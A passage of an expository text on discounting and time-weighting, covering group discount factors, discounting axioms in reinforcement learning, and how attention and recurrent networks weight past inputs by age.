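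Millner and Heal defend the shift with a story about twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60 and divide it equally. Ada spends her half quickly. Ten years later, a planner with fixed weights would divide the twins' remaining money equally, giving Ada some of Bertha's savings. Millner and Heal expect most people to find this unfair, since Ada has already had her share. They think fixed weights more plausibly describe successive generations who inherit an oil field, because each generation weighs only its own members' opinions.

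*On the time consistency of collective preferences* (Alcalá, 2018) shows that when members pool their capital and divide what they consume, their own efficient choices can produce the shifting weights. The group's factor for the next period is the weighted mean of its members' factors. With weights like the couple's, it would start at 0.65, rise to 0.685 a day later and approach 0.8 over time. As in the story of the twins, impatient members accept less later in return for more now. This defence of the shifting weights is weaker for Constantine, who shares everything with Patience and so never receives a larger share.

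### Averaging the rates instead of the weights

A group can also combine its members' weights by taking their geometric mean, which averages their decay rates. For the couple, this mean is the square root of 0.5^t × 0.8^t, or about 0.632^t, which is exponential.

Chambers and colleagues prove that for choices between single dated payments, only a geometric mean, possibly weighted, meets three conditions. First, the group must respect unanimous preferences. Second, its comparison of two dates must depend only on how its members compare those dates. Third, applying the method again at a later date must give the same preferences as the original plan. An ordinary average fails the third condition. If the couple took a fresh average tomorrow, the factor for the following day would be 0.65, but their original average implied 0.685.

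A group that uses the geometric mean to choose between streams of payments can reject the one that all its members want. At the geometric mean of 0.632, the plan that both Constantine and Patience want is worth about −0.8, so the couple would reject it. The table compares the couple's choices under four methods.

| Method | 10 today or 15 tomorrow? | Asked today: 10 tomorrow or 15 the day after? | The same choice, asked tomorrow | Accept the plan both want? |
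|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with fixed equal weights | 10 | 15 | 10 | Yes |
| Sum with shifting weights | 10 | 15 | 15 | Yes |
| Geometric mean | 10 | 10 | 10 | No |
| Patience decides alone | 15 | 15 | 15 | Yes |

The geometric mean also gives a very impatient member a lot of influence. If Constantine's discount factor were 0.001, the couple's would be about 0.03, and they would ignore almost everything after today. An ordinary average of their two weights would still give a payment in ten days half the weight that Patience gives it.

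### Keeping a set of rates

Dong-Xuan and Bich don't combine the discount factors at all. In their variational discounting, a cautious planner evaluates a stream of utilities x with every factor, adds a penalty c(q) for factors she trusts less, and takes the lowest result:

$$I(x)=\min_q\left\{(1-q)\sum_t q^t x_t+c(q)\right\}$$

A penalty of zero means full confidence in a discount factor, while an infinite penalty excludes it. Multiplying the discounted sum by 1 − q gives a constant stream the same value under every discount factor q.

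Suppose a project costs 10 units of utility today and returns 15 tomorrow. Its value is −1.25 with a discount factor of q = 0.5 and 0.4 with q = 0.8. If the planner puts a penalty of 1 on q = 0.5 and none on q = 0.8, adding the penalties gives −0.25 and 0.4. She judges the project by the lower result, so she rejects it. If the project starts a day later, the two results are 0.375 and 0.32, so she accepts it. When the next day comes, she will want to put it off again.

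Dong-Xuan and Bich acknowledge that their planner is time inconsistent. Their main condition requires only that a project worth doing now is still worth doing if it starts one period later, so it allows a delay to make a bad project acceptable. The planner's choices also depend on size, because she would accept a project she rejects today if it were half as large. Size stops mattering if every penalty is either zero or infinite, because she then assumes the worst of the discount factors she considers possible.

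In return, the planner never overrules unanimous experts. Dong-Xuan and Bich prove that, to guarantee this, she must use only discount factors that at least one expert recommends. She could not use 0.65, for example, if each expert recommended either 0.5 or 0.8.

### Signals that age at different speeds

A single q for all signals has the same weakness as a single discount factor for a group. Suppose oil tests have a discount factor of 0.9 per hour and vibration readings have 0.5. The engineer has one fresh signal of each kind, with equal intrinsic weights, so her belief is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). Ten hours later, the oil test counts (0.9/0.5)^10, or about 357, times as much as the vibration reading. Her belief has changed to (0.102, 0.798, 0.1), although she has received no new signals.

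She still satisfies strict weighted averaging, and stationarity fails only between signals of different kinds. Two oil tests an hour apart keep the same relative weight however long she waits, so Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi's result can still apply to oil tests alone, if those tests produce varied enough beliefs.

If she cannot tell which kind a signal is, she could give every signal the average of the two curves. That also violates stationarity, but it brings the weights of older and newer signals closer together over time, whereas separate rates drive the weights of the two kinds apart. For example, an hour-old signal has 70 per cent of the weight of a fresh one, and ten hours later it has 90 per cent of the other signal's weight.

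Separate decay rates are preferable when the quantity of interest changes, some kinds of signal clearly expire faster than others, and there may be long gaps without news. In Karhade's retrieval test, using a single rate for every fact did far worse than ignoring age. Separate rates also require only one pair of running totals for each kind of signal.

A common q is better when the question concerns a fixed fact, because the engineer's belief should not drift while she waits. It is also a reasonable simplification when the rates are similar or the waits are short. With factors of 0.90 and 0.88, two initially equal weights differ by only 25 per cent after ten hours, but by a factor of more than nine after a hundred. If there is too little data to estimate the rates separately, estimation errors could easily do more harm than using a common rate.

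A designer who chooses separate rates should check what the system's beliefs will be after a long period without new signals, because the kind of signal that decays most slowly eventually outweighs all the others. Even if the vibration reading had a hundred times the intrinsic weight of the oil test, the oil test would count for more after eight hours. If oil tests are too unreliable to dominate in this way, the designer can add a prior with a discount factor of 1, which will eventually outweigh them.

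## Discounting in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from experience which actions bring the most reward, and its designers usually weight future rewards exponentially, as Samuelson did. The standard setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Its return is the discounted sum of its rewards,

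$$r_1+q\,r_2+q^2\,r_3+\dots$$

where most researchers in the field write γ for q. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the value of a state under a policy is the expected return from starting there and following it.

Suppose an agent runs a machine. In good order the machine earns 6 in a day and is worn the next day. A worn machine earns 1 a day and stays worn, but the agent can instead spend a day and 2 units of money on a repair that restores it. If V is the best value the agent can achieve from each state, then

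$$\begin{aligned}V(\text{good})&=6+q\,V(\text{worn})\\V(\text{worn})&=\max\{\,1+q\,V(\text{worn}),\;-2+q\,V(\text{good})\,\}\end{aligned}$$

These are examples of the Bellman equation, in which a state's value is the highest sum, over the available actions, of the immediate reward and q times the expected value of the next state. With q = 0.9, a good machine is worth about 22.1 and a worn one about 17.9, and the agent repairs the machine every time it wears out. With q = 0.5, the values are 7 and 2, and the agent never repairs it. The best policy changes at q = 0.6.

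One way to solve the equation is to guess the values, put the guesses into the right-hand side, and repeat with the results. If the guesses are wrong by at most 10, the next ones are wrong by at most 10q, so the errors shrink toward zero when q is below 1. Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that dynamic programming does this for all states at once, using known probabilities. Reinforcement learning updates its estimates from one observed step at a time. It can therefore handle much larger problems, but it converges more slowly, and outside small problems it has no general guarantee of converging to the best policy.

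### Why one policy is best at every step

The agent's policy depends on the machine's state but not on the date. A constant discount factor q makes this possible. After one step, the remaining rewards have weights of q, q², q³ and so on, which are the original weights multiplied by q, so the agent ranks its options in a given state the same way whenever it reaches that state. Hyperbolic weights do not keep their proportions, so the Bellman equation, which sets today's value equal to today's reward plus a fixed multiple of tomorrow's value, no longer holds.

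Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, proves the result without assuming that the factor is constant. The proof starts with an optimal policy that may use a different rule at each step. An agent that uses the first rule for one step and then restarts the whole policy does at least as well, because no other continuation from the next state is better than an optimal policy. Repeating the argument shows that using the first rule forever is also optimal. The proof assumes that the agent doesn't change its mind about later plans and that the very distant future makes little difference.

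### Preference or convenience

A designer may choose q to reflect what she wants or to make computation easier. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give reasons of both kinds. An agent might have a fixed chance 1 − q of dying at each step, or face a fixed interest rate. Exponential weights also keep the total finite and simplify the mathematics.

The two kinds of reason can conflict. If the machine's owner wants the highest long-run earnings, the agent should repair it, because a cycle of repair and use earns 2 a day on average instead of 1. A designer might still choose q = 0.5 because a low factor makes learning more stable, and the agent would then leave the machine worn.

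Small changes in q can matter too. Pitis points out that raising q from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant endless income by more than 10 per cent. The effect of q also depends on what counts as a step. Suppose a language model receives a single reward at the end of its answer, and every token (a word or part of a word) is a step. With q = 0.99, the reward for a correct answer of 1,000 tokens is discounted to 0.004 per cent of its original value, and a correct answer 100 tokens shorter is worth 2.7 times as much. Setting q to 1 removes this pressure to be brief, and the return stays finite if answers have a maximum length.

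Some researchers leave q out of the definition of the problem. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, note that a designer can reproduce a constant discount factor by adding a chance of 1 − q that the process ends after each step. If a machine has a 10 per cent chance of being scrapped each day, for example, q = 0.9 is its daily chance of survival rather than a preference.

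### Axioms for reward and discount

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that any goal can be treated as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward, an idea known as the reward hypothesis. Several researchers have since looked for the exact conditions under which it holds.

Pitis starts from preferences between prospects. A prospect is a starting state together with a policy for everything that follows, and the agent can also rank lotteries between prospects. Four of the seven axioms are the standard ones for expected utility. Under the fifth, policies that produce the same behaviour are equally good. Dynamic consistency requires the agent to rank plans for the time after an action the same way before and after taking it. Horizon continuity requires that if the agent follows one policy for n steps and then switches to another, the utility approaches that of never switching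 as n grows. An agent that satisfies all seven has a utility of

$$U(s,a,\text{plan})=R(s,a)+\Gamma(s,a)\,E\left[U(s',\text{plan})\right]$$

where s is the state, a the action and s′ the next state. The discount factor Γ can be different for every state and action.

The main step of the proof considers a given state and action, for which the agent ranks later plans the same way before and after acting. Both rankings come from expected utilities. Two expected utilities that rank all lotteries alike can differ only in their zero and unit, so the utility before the action is a constant plus a positive multiple of the utility after it. The constant is the reward and the multiple is the discount factor. The argument does not relate the discount factors for different actions.

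Pitis shows with an example that this freedom matters. A walker follows a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path, and can step down one level at a time but never climb back. The table lists reasonable-looking utilities for seven walks and their values in a model with one state per path and a constant discount factor of 0.9.

| Walk | Utility | Value with q = 0.9 throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Low forever | 100 | 100 |
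| Middle, stepping down at once | 80 | 80 |
| High, stepping down twice at once | 70 | 70 |
| Middle for one step, then down | 70 | 70 |
| High for one step, then down twice | 60 | 60 |
| High forever | 50 | −30 |
| Middle forever | 0 | −20 |

The fourth walk is worth 70 and starts with a step along the middle path, which leads to a walk worth 80. With a discount factor of 0.9, that step must have a reward of 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2, so staying on the middle path forever gives a total discounted reward of −20. The same calculation gives a reward of −3 for a step along the high path and a total of −30 for staying there forever. The model therefore ranks the last two walks in the wrong order, and so would a model with any other constant factor below 1. All seven utilities come out right if the high path has a factor of 0.5 and a reward of 25, and the middle path has a factor of 0.875 and no reward.

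With the constant factor, the walker still steps down at once, which is the best choice. Pitis proves more generally that, for any constant q below 1, some reward function gives the right optimal policy and the right values for it. Only the ranking of worse policies can be wrong. This guarantee is of limited use in practice, because agents in complicated environments often have to settle for a suboptimal policy.

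Γ can exceed 1 in places. Suppose the factor on the high path is 1.2, but half the time the walker trips and slides to the middle path, which is worth 80. The value of trying to stay high is then V = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5V + 40), so V = 182.5. The total is finite because the walker is certain to trip eventually.

### The condition that makes the factor constant

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derive a similar formula from preferences over trajectories, which are records of states and actions. They add memorylessness to the four standard axioms, which means that an agent comparing two futures from the same state can ignore how it got there. Each single-step transition then has a reward and a positive multiplier that scales all later rewards. A stronger axiom, additivity, makes every multiplier equal to 1, so neither axiom singles out a constant factor below 1.

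Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, cover both cases with an axiom called temporal γ-indifference. Let A and B be two possible futures, and let t·A mean transition t followed by A. The axiom requires that putting t first multiplies the strength of the agent's preference between A and B by a number γ(t) between 0 and 1. Lotteries make "strength" precise:

$$p\,(t\cdot A)+(1-p)\,B\;\sim\;p\,(t\cdot B)+(1-p)\,A$$

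where p is 1/(1 + γ(t)). If γ(t) is 1, these are coin tosses, and the agent does not mind which of the two futures t delays. Together with the standard axioms, the condition holds if and only if the agent's utility satisfies

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

for every transition t and later history h. An observer can find γ(t) by comparing one occurrence of t with two in a row, which are worth 1 + γ(t) times as much, unless t is worth nothing. If one day's work is worth 6 to the agent and two such days are worth 11.4, the factor is 0.9.

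The factor can still vary between transitions. To make it constant, the agent must also be indifferent to swapping the first steps of two futures:

$$\tfrac12(t\cdot A)+\tfrac12(t'\cdot B)\;\sim\;\tfrac12(t'\cdot A)+\tfrac12(t\cdot B)$$

Bowling and colleagues derive this for the case where every factor is 1. Substituting their general formula shows that the two sides are equal exactly when

$$\left(\gamma(t)-\gamma(t')\right)\left(u(A)-u(B)\right)=0$$

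So unless the agent is indifferent between all futures, the swap condition holds for every pair of transitions if and only if all transitions have the same factor. Ensuring that this factor is below 1 requires a further assumption, such as horizon continuity in a process that can go on forever.

In other words, the agent must care only about how likely each first step and each future is, not about how they are paired. Suppose that running the machine hard has a factor of 0.5 and running it gently has 0.9, and that the agent will face a future worth 10 or one worth nothing. It would rather run the machine gently before the good future, because that preserves 9 units of value instead of 5. This preference could well be reasonable if hard running might destroy the machine. In Koopmans's theorem, initial-tradeoff independence prevented this kind of interaction between periods. Stationarity ruled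 out separate decay rates for the engineer's signals because the signals aged at the same time. The agent's transitions follow one another, so memorylessness allows their factors to differ.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the other axioms exclude goals with options the agent cannot compare, or with values that do not fit on a single scale. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with constraints can also violate these axioms. An agent that maximises one reward while keeping the expected total of another above zero may prefer lottery A to B, but reverse that preference once each is mixed in the same proportion with the same third outcome.

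### Consistent without being exponential

Lattimore and Hutter approach the question from the other end. They let an agent's weights change in any way as it gets older, and ask when it will keep to its plans. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent gives at step k to a reward at step t. It is time consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a number α such that

$$d(k,t)=\alpha\,d(1,t)\quad\text{for all }t\ge k$$

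The remaining weights must stay proportional to the original ones. Otherwise, the ratio between the weights of two future dates would change, and the agent would reverse its choice between some pair of rewards on those dates. Proportionality is also sufficient to prevent such reversals, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which plan is best.

| Rule | Weights at step 1 for steps 3, 4, 5 and 6 | Weights at step 3 for the same steps | Consistent? |
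|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, q = 0.5 | 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 | 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | Yes |
| Fixed lifetime of five steps | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | Yes |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, 1/6 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 | No |
| Sliding horizon of two steps | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | No |

The agent with a fixed lifetime is consistent, although its weights are not exponential, because each weight is attached to a date in advance. Any other list of weights fixed this way would also make it consistent. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) uses a fixed lifetime for this reason. If the weights also slide, meaning that they depend only on the delay from the present (time invariance), they must be exponential for the agent to be consistent. This is Strotz's result in discrete time.

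An agent with a sliding horizon can put off a reward forever. Lattimore and Hutter describe a game in which an agent at step n can either collect n/(n+1) and finish, or wait. At step 1, an agent that looks two steps ahead can have 1/2 now or 2/3 at the next step, so it waits. At step 2 it can have 2/3 now or 3/4 at the next step, so it waits again. It does the same at every later step and gets nothing. An exponential agent with q = 0.9 plans from the start to take 3/4 at step 3, and does so. Game-playing programs often search a fixed number of moves ahead, but Lattimore and Hutter think serious trouble is rare because few strategic games have rewards like these.

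An agent that knows its weights will change could treat its later selves as players in a game and look for a plan that none of them would want to abandon on their own. The waiting game has two such plans. In one, the agent would collect at any odd step, so it gets 1/2. In the other, it would collect at any even step, so it gets 2/3. The weights alone do not determine which plan its later selves will follow. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the agent's loss, judged by its original weights, is limited by the total amount by which the weights differ from step to step, so small inconsistencies matter less and rounding errors in q are harmless.

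### Time limits and average reward

A fixed lifetime keeps the agent consistent but makes its best policy depend on the date. Suppose the agent runs the machine for a known number of days and adds up its earnings without discounting. With two days left and a worn machine, it should repair, because −2 + 6 is more than 1 + 1. On the last day it should not, because a repair would cost 2 and earn nothing. No policy that depends only on the machine's condition can do both. Adding the number of days left to the state makes such a policy possible and restores the Bellman equation. If the run instead had the same probability of ending each day, the agent would not need this extra information, because a constant probability of ending is equivalent to exponential discounting.

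An agent can instead maximise its average reward per step over an endless future. This favours repairing the machine, with an average of 2 instead of 1, and requires no discount factor. But anything that happens only once does not affect the average, so the agent would be indifferent to a bonus of 1,000 on the first day. Maximising the average also violates horizon continuity, because an agent that repairs the machine for a million days and then stops forever still averages 1. Bowling and colleagues include average reward in their framework by giving every transition a factor of 1 and preferring the policy whose running total is eventually higher and stays higher. A higher average guarantees this, and when two averages are equal, a bonus on the first day can break the tie.

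### Agents that learn several horizons

Agents that discount hyperbolically cannot use the Bellman equation directly, but they can apply it separately for each of many discount factors and combine the results. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019), Fedus, Gelada and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the value of each action in this way. Because a hyperbolic curve is a mixture of exponential ones, a weighted sum of the estimates approximates the hyperbolic value.

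They first tested this in Pathworld, an artificial environment where the agent chooses one of several paths. Path i takes i² steps and gives a reward of i at the end. Within each episode, the agent faces a constant but unknown risk of dying at each step. The risks followed an exponential distribution with a mean rate of 0.05, so the correct weights were hyperbolic. The mean squared error of the estimated path values was 0.002 for the hyperbolic agent and 0.566 for the best exponential one. An agent with q = 0.975 still chose the best path, but it undervalued long ones. At that discount factor, a reward of 10 after 100 steps is worth 0.80, but its true value is 10/6, about 1.67.

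The advantage was much smaller when the agent's assumptions were wrong. With risks drawn from a uniform distribution, the errors were 0.235 for the hyperbolic agent and 0.266 for an exponential agent with q = 0.975. Pathworld also involves only one decision, so it could not show whether a hyperbolic agent would reverse its plans. To avoid reversing them, the agent would have to lower k the longer it survived, like the person waiting for a reward with an unknown hazard.

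Fedus and colleagues then tested the method on Atari video games, where it improved on a strong existing agent in 14 of 19. A second version, which learned all the horizons but acted on a single exponential value, did about equally well, so the improvement apparently came from the extra learning task and not from hyperbolic choices.

### Combining objectives with different factors

The clearest failure comes from adding objectives that each have a constant discount factor. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent that can work or play each day. Play has a reward of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.5, while work has a reward of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals.

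| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same four totals and makes the same choice, so it ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table. Constantine and Patience had the same problem, and Pitis proves that it also arises when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the agent and each objective satisfy the expected-utility axioms and dynamic consistency, and the agent is indifferent whenever all its objectives are. Its value must then be a weighted sum of the objectives' values, with the same weights in every state. The Bellman equations for the sum and its parts imply that each objective's discount factor must equal the agent's own, so no such agent exists if the factors differ.

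The agent can avoid this problem by multiplying each objective's weight by its discount factor after every step, the same rule that would keep Constantine and Patience to their plans. On the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, while working from now on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent starts work as planned.

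The reward for an action now depends on the past as well as on the current state and action, which is what Pitis means by "non-Markovian". The agent needs only one extra number for each objective, the running product of that objective's discount factors. It doesn't have to store the whole history, which would quickly become impossible. In the work and play example, both factors are constant, so the agent needs only the number of days that have passed to determine the weights. It needs the running products when the factors vary with state and action, as they can under Pitis's earlier axioms.

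Pitis doubts that an agent should always keep to its first plan, since its tastes or the people it serves may change. The proposed compromise is historical discounting. At every step, the agent replaces part of each old weight with a fresh one, so the influence of earlier preferences fades exponentially. A setting η between 0 and 1 controls how much of the old weight it keeps. Pitis tried this with an agent whose taste shifts over ten days from constant to occasional play.

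| η | Best behaviour | Value by the first day's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Play for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Play for 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Play once, work for 14 days, then play every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 1 | Play once, then work forever | 3.200 |

With η at 0.9, the agent gets 97 per cent of the value expected from its first plan and still adapts to its new taste. It is no longer strictly time consistent, but that seems a minor drawback when its tastes have changed.

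Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, studies how much of the past an agent with a finite horizon must remember when its patience and attitude to risk can depend on everything that has happened, as with someone who has got used to a high level of spending. The agent can store two histories as the same memory state if they end in the same physical state, it is indifferent between them under every plan for the future, and both conditions still hold after any further step is added to both histories. Haskell proves that this is the smallest memory that lets the agent evaluate plans one step at a time. If the agent's feasible choices also depend only on the memory state, then under some technical conditions it can find an optimal policy with a Bellman equation, even if its preferences have no constant discount factor.

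## How attention and recurrent networks weight past inputs

A language model predicts the next token of a text from tokens that arrived at different times, so it also has to weight signals by age. In a transformer, the standard design, components called attention heads do this. A head turns each token into a key and a value, both lists of numbers, and turns the current token into a query. The dot product of the query with an input's key gives that input a score, s, which is high when the two match. Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Transformer*, write the output as

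$$\text{output}=\frac{\sum_x e^{s(x)}\,v(x)}{\sum_x e^{s(x)}}$$

where v(x) is the value of input x. This is the normalised average of Theorem 1, with e to the power of the score as the intrinsic weight and the value in place of the belief. As with log-odds, it does not matter that the values are not probabilities. For a fixed query and fixed keys and values, one head satisfies strict weighted averaging, because e to any power is positive. Richness is easy to meet as well, since Lin and colleagues use values of 64 or 128 numbers, and three of those will hardly ever lie on one line.

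An attention head can make one input's weight tiny compared with another's, but not zero. An input whose score is 20 points higher than another's has about 485 million times its weight. The weights are computed separately for each query, so the same inputs can have quite different weights when the next token arrives.

### A penalty for distance

The formula so far ignores the order of the inputs. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, add order by subtracting a penalty from each score. The penalty is a fixed slope m times the input's distance t from the current token. Their method, ALiBi (attention with linear biases), gives each input the weight

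$$e^{s(x)-mt}=e^{s(x)}\times\left(e^{-m}\right)^{t}$$

This has the form w(x) times q to the power of age, with q = e^(−m), so the head satisfies stationarity as well as averaging. A head with a slope of 0.693, scores of 0, 0.693 and 0, and the engineer's three beliefs as values would output (0.411, 0.411, 0.178), the same result she got. In a model with eight heads, the slopes run from 1/2 to 1/256. A slope of 1/2 gives a discount factor of 0.61 and a half-life of 1.4 tokens, and a slope of 1/256 gives 0.996 and 177 tokens.

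Press and colleagues wanted models trained on short texts to work on longer ones; they were not trying to satisfy any axiom. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 1,024 tokens at a time, predicted texts of 2,048 tokens as well as a model trained at that length with an older method. They picked the slopes by hand after trying about ten sets. Models that learned the slopes did not handle longer texts well.

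ALiBi changes only the weights, whereas the older method adds a position signal to each token before the first layer. That signal also affects the values, so the output from even a single input can change as the input ages, which violates stationarity.

In text, time cannot pass without new input, because a token's age grows only when other tokens arrive. To test stationarity, we have to imagine that the new tokens score so low that they get almost no weight, and that the query stays the same. A running model rarely meets either condition. The current token usually gets some of the weight in the average, and because it is always new, it acts like a prior that does not age.

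A method from the T5 language model adds a learned number to each attention score, depending on the distance. Each short distance has its own number, but beyond a certain point several distances share one. The head still averages, but its weights can follow almost any curve. Because some neighbouring distances share a number, the head can be stationary only if it ignores age.

### Rotary encoding

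Rotary position encoding, another common method, treats the numbers in each query and key as pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Qin, Shen and Zhong (2025), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Decay in Linear Attention*, give the rotation as a matrix. For one pair, the score works out as

$$r\cos(\theta t+\varphi)$$

where t is the distance between the query and the input, θ is the rotation per token, and r and φ depend on the original query and key. If the query and all the inputs move 100 positions later, every distance stays the same and so does the output. This matches the assumption that the engineer's belief does not depend on the time of day.

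The rotary head fails stationarity because the relative weight of two inputs can change as both move further from the query. Suppose two inputs both have r = 2 and φ = 0, and θ is half a radian. At distances of 1 and 2, the newer input has 1.96 times the weight of the older one. Five tokens later, at distances of 6 and 7, it has only 0.90 times the weight.

Real heads add up many such terms with different rotation speeds, but the resulting weights still cannot be both stationary and decaying. Exponentially decaying weights require the score to fall by the same amount with every token, without limit, and a sum of cosines is bounded. A rotary head that is stationary at all distances must therefore have q = 1.

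In *Numerical Investigation of Sequence Modeling Theory using Controllable Memory Functions*, Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2025) consider rules that are linear and continuous, use only past inputs, and give the same output, shifted, when all the inputs are shifted. They prove that every such rule multiplies each past input by a weight that depends only on the input's age, and that these weights can be any sequence whose squares have a finite sum. Independence of the clock alone therefore restricts the weights very little.

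### Several heads and several layers

A transformer layer combines the outputs of several heads, which usually have different slopes if the layer uses ALiBi. This mixes decay rates, as the engineer did when she averaged her two curves, but in a different order. She averaged first and then divided by the total weight, which kept averaging but broke stationarity. Each head divides by its own total before the layer combines the outputs, which keeps stationarity but breaks averaging.

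Suppose two heads have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the layer takes the mean of their outputs, and all inputs have equal scores. If one input is new and another is five tokens old, the new one gets about 4.0 times the weight of the old one. Adding a third input that is six tokens old raises that ratio to about 4.6. The third input gets a large share of the weight in the slow head (0.9) and almost none in the fast one, so it reduces the slow head's influence on the ratio, and the slow head is the one that gives the older input more weight. The averaging condition therefore fails, because the relative weights of two inputs depend on which other inputs are present. Stationarity still holds, because each head's output stays the same when all the inputs recede equally.

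Press and colleagues also tried drawing the slopes at random from an exponential distribution, which worked well in some cases but was unreliable. A mixture of exponentials with these slopes would otherwise give hyperbolic weights, but the layer's weights are not hyperbolic because each head normalises separately.

Stacked attention layers weight inputs unequally even without any decay, when each layer takes an equal average. Suppose there are three inputs in order, with equal scores and no distance penalty. The first layer replaces each input with the average of itself and everything before it, and the second layer averages the three results. The oldest input gets 11/18 of the total weight, the middle one 5/18 and the newest 2/18. With only the first two inputs, the shares are 3/4 and 1/4, so adding the third lowers the ratio between the first two from 3 to 2.2.

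In a real model, context can change the values being averaged as well as their weights. After one layer, the value for "bank" can depend on whether "river" came before it, so the input no longer has a value of its own. Stationarity can still hold with linear penalties, because the first layer's results for the inputs depend only on the gaps between them.

### Recurrent networks with a fixed decay

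A recurrent network keeps a state of fixed size instead of storing every past input. Many recent designs use a table of running totals, S, which they update at each token by

$$S_t=\gamma S_{t-1}+k_t v_t^{\top}$$

where k and v are the token's key and value and γ is the decay factor. Multiplying the table by the current query gives the output. An input of age t then counts in proportion to γ to the power of t times the match between its key and the query. Retention networks work this way, with the same γ at every position. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) describes theirs as the simplest decay and the fastest to run, at the price of ignoring content. The exponential weights come from the small linear memory, as they did for the engineer's running totals.

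If the network also divides by the total weight, and all the matches are positive, it meets the same conditions as an ALiBi head. Most such networks leave out the division, as Lin and colleagues point out. The output is then a sum that shrinks by a factor of γ with each token that passes but keeps the same direction. Some designs rescale each head's output to a standard size, which largely removes the shrinkage. The output for two combined sets of inputs then lies between the separate outputs in direction, but generally not on the straight line between them, where an average would lie.

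Other designs give each number in the key, called a channel, its own decay factor. Even if these factors stay fixed, an input's weight is a sum of exponentials with different rates. Two inputs that use different channels lose weight at different rates, as the engineer's oil tests and vibration readings do, so stationarity fails.

### Gates

Mamba-2, a recurrent model, computes a new decay factor at every token. Lin and colleagues applied this idea to attention in the Forgetting Transformer, where each token produces a gate between 0 and 1. An input's weight is e^score multiplied by the gates of all later tokens. If every gate equals e^(−m), the weighting is the same as ALiBi's. *Selective Rotary Position Embedding* (2025) calls the general case "selective exponential decay".

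Suppose the engineer used such a rule. Her two signals have equal scores, and the newer one has a gate of 0.9, so the older one counts 0.9 times as much. She then learns that a mechanic replaced the gearbox between the two signals. If the message about the replacement has a gate of 0.1, the older signal's relative weight falls to 0.09. This violates averaging, but it is sensible because a reading from the old gearbox provides little information about the new one.

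Later tokens do not change the ratio between the weights of earlier inputs, because each new token multiplies all those weights by the same gate, which cancels when the head divides by the total. The gated head is therefore stationary in the same sense as an ALiBi head. In effect, it weights inputs exponentially by a clock that runs at varying speed. An ordinary word moves the clock forward slightly, and the message about the gearbox moves it forward a lot. Proposition 1 does not apply because adding or removing an input changes how much time has passed on this clock for the others.

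In a single layer of a linear recurrent model, each token's gate depends only on that token. *When Less Memory Helps* (2026) explains that the model needs two layers for earlier history to affect what it saves. The lower layer stores a cue and passes it to the gates above. The LSTM, an older design, needs only one layer because its gates depend on the previous state. In either design, the same input could erase the past in one context and leave it intact in another.

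### The curse of memory

Proposition 1 is about which weights an agent may use, while a separate group of theorems covers which weighting curves a recurrent network can learn. In *On the Curse of Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Li, E and colleagues (2020) studied linear networks in continuous time, which weight past inputs by the same sums of exponentials that several running totals produce. With enough units, such a network can approximate any target in a broad class as closely as desired, but it may need many units when the target's memory fades slowly.

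For a memory that falls like t to the power of −(1 + ω), their estimate of the number of units is proportional to

$$\omega\,\varepsilon^{-1/\omega}$$

where ε is the permitted error. With an error of 0.1, this is 10 for ω = 1, 50 for ω = 0.5 and 2,500 for ω = 0.25. But it is only an upper bound, and Li and colleagues left open whether so many units are really necessary.

In *The Cost of Long Memory*, Song (2026) proved matching upper and lower bounds for a related problem, in which a network forecasts a series where the influence of past values follows a fixed power law. The number of exponentials needed grows with the square of log(1/τ), where τ is the extra forecast error, so reducing τ from 1/100 to 1/10,000 requires only about four times as many. This is consistent with the result of Li and colleagues, because Song fixes the power law and improves the accuracy, while they fix the accuracy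 and lengthen the memory.

Training can be harder than approximation. Li and colleagues considered a target with a short-term part and a further effect at a long delay of 1/ω. Once the network has learned the short-term part, gradient descent (repeatedly adjusting the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest) can stall for a time that grows exponentially with the delay. The remaining error is at long delays, where the network's exponentials are nearly zero, so small adjustments hardly affect it. With a decay factor of 0.5, for example, an input 20 steps back has about a millionth of its original weight.

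*Inverse Approximation Theory for Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Li and Li, 2023) examines whether nonlinear networks avoid the problem. It shows that, under some technical conditions, any target that a recurrent network can approximate stably must have a memory that fades at least as fast as some exponential. "Stably" means roughly that small changes to the network's parameters must not make the error jump, however large the network becomes.

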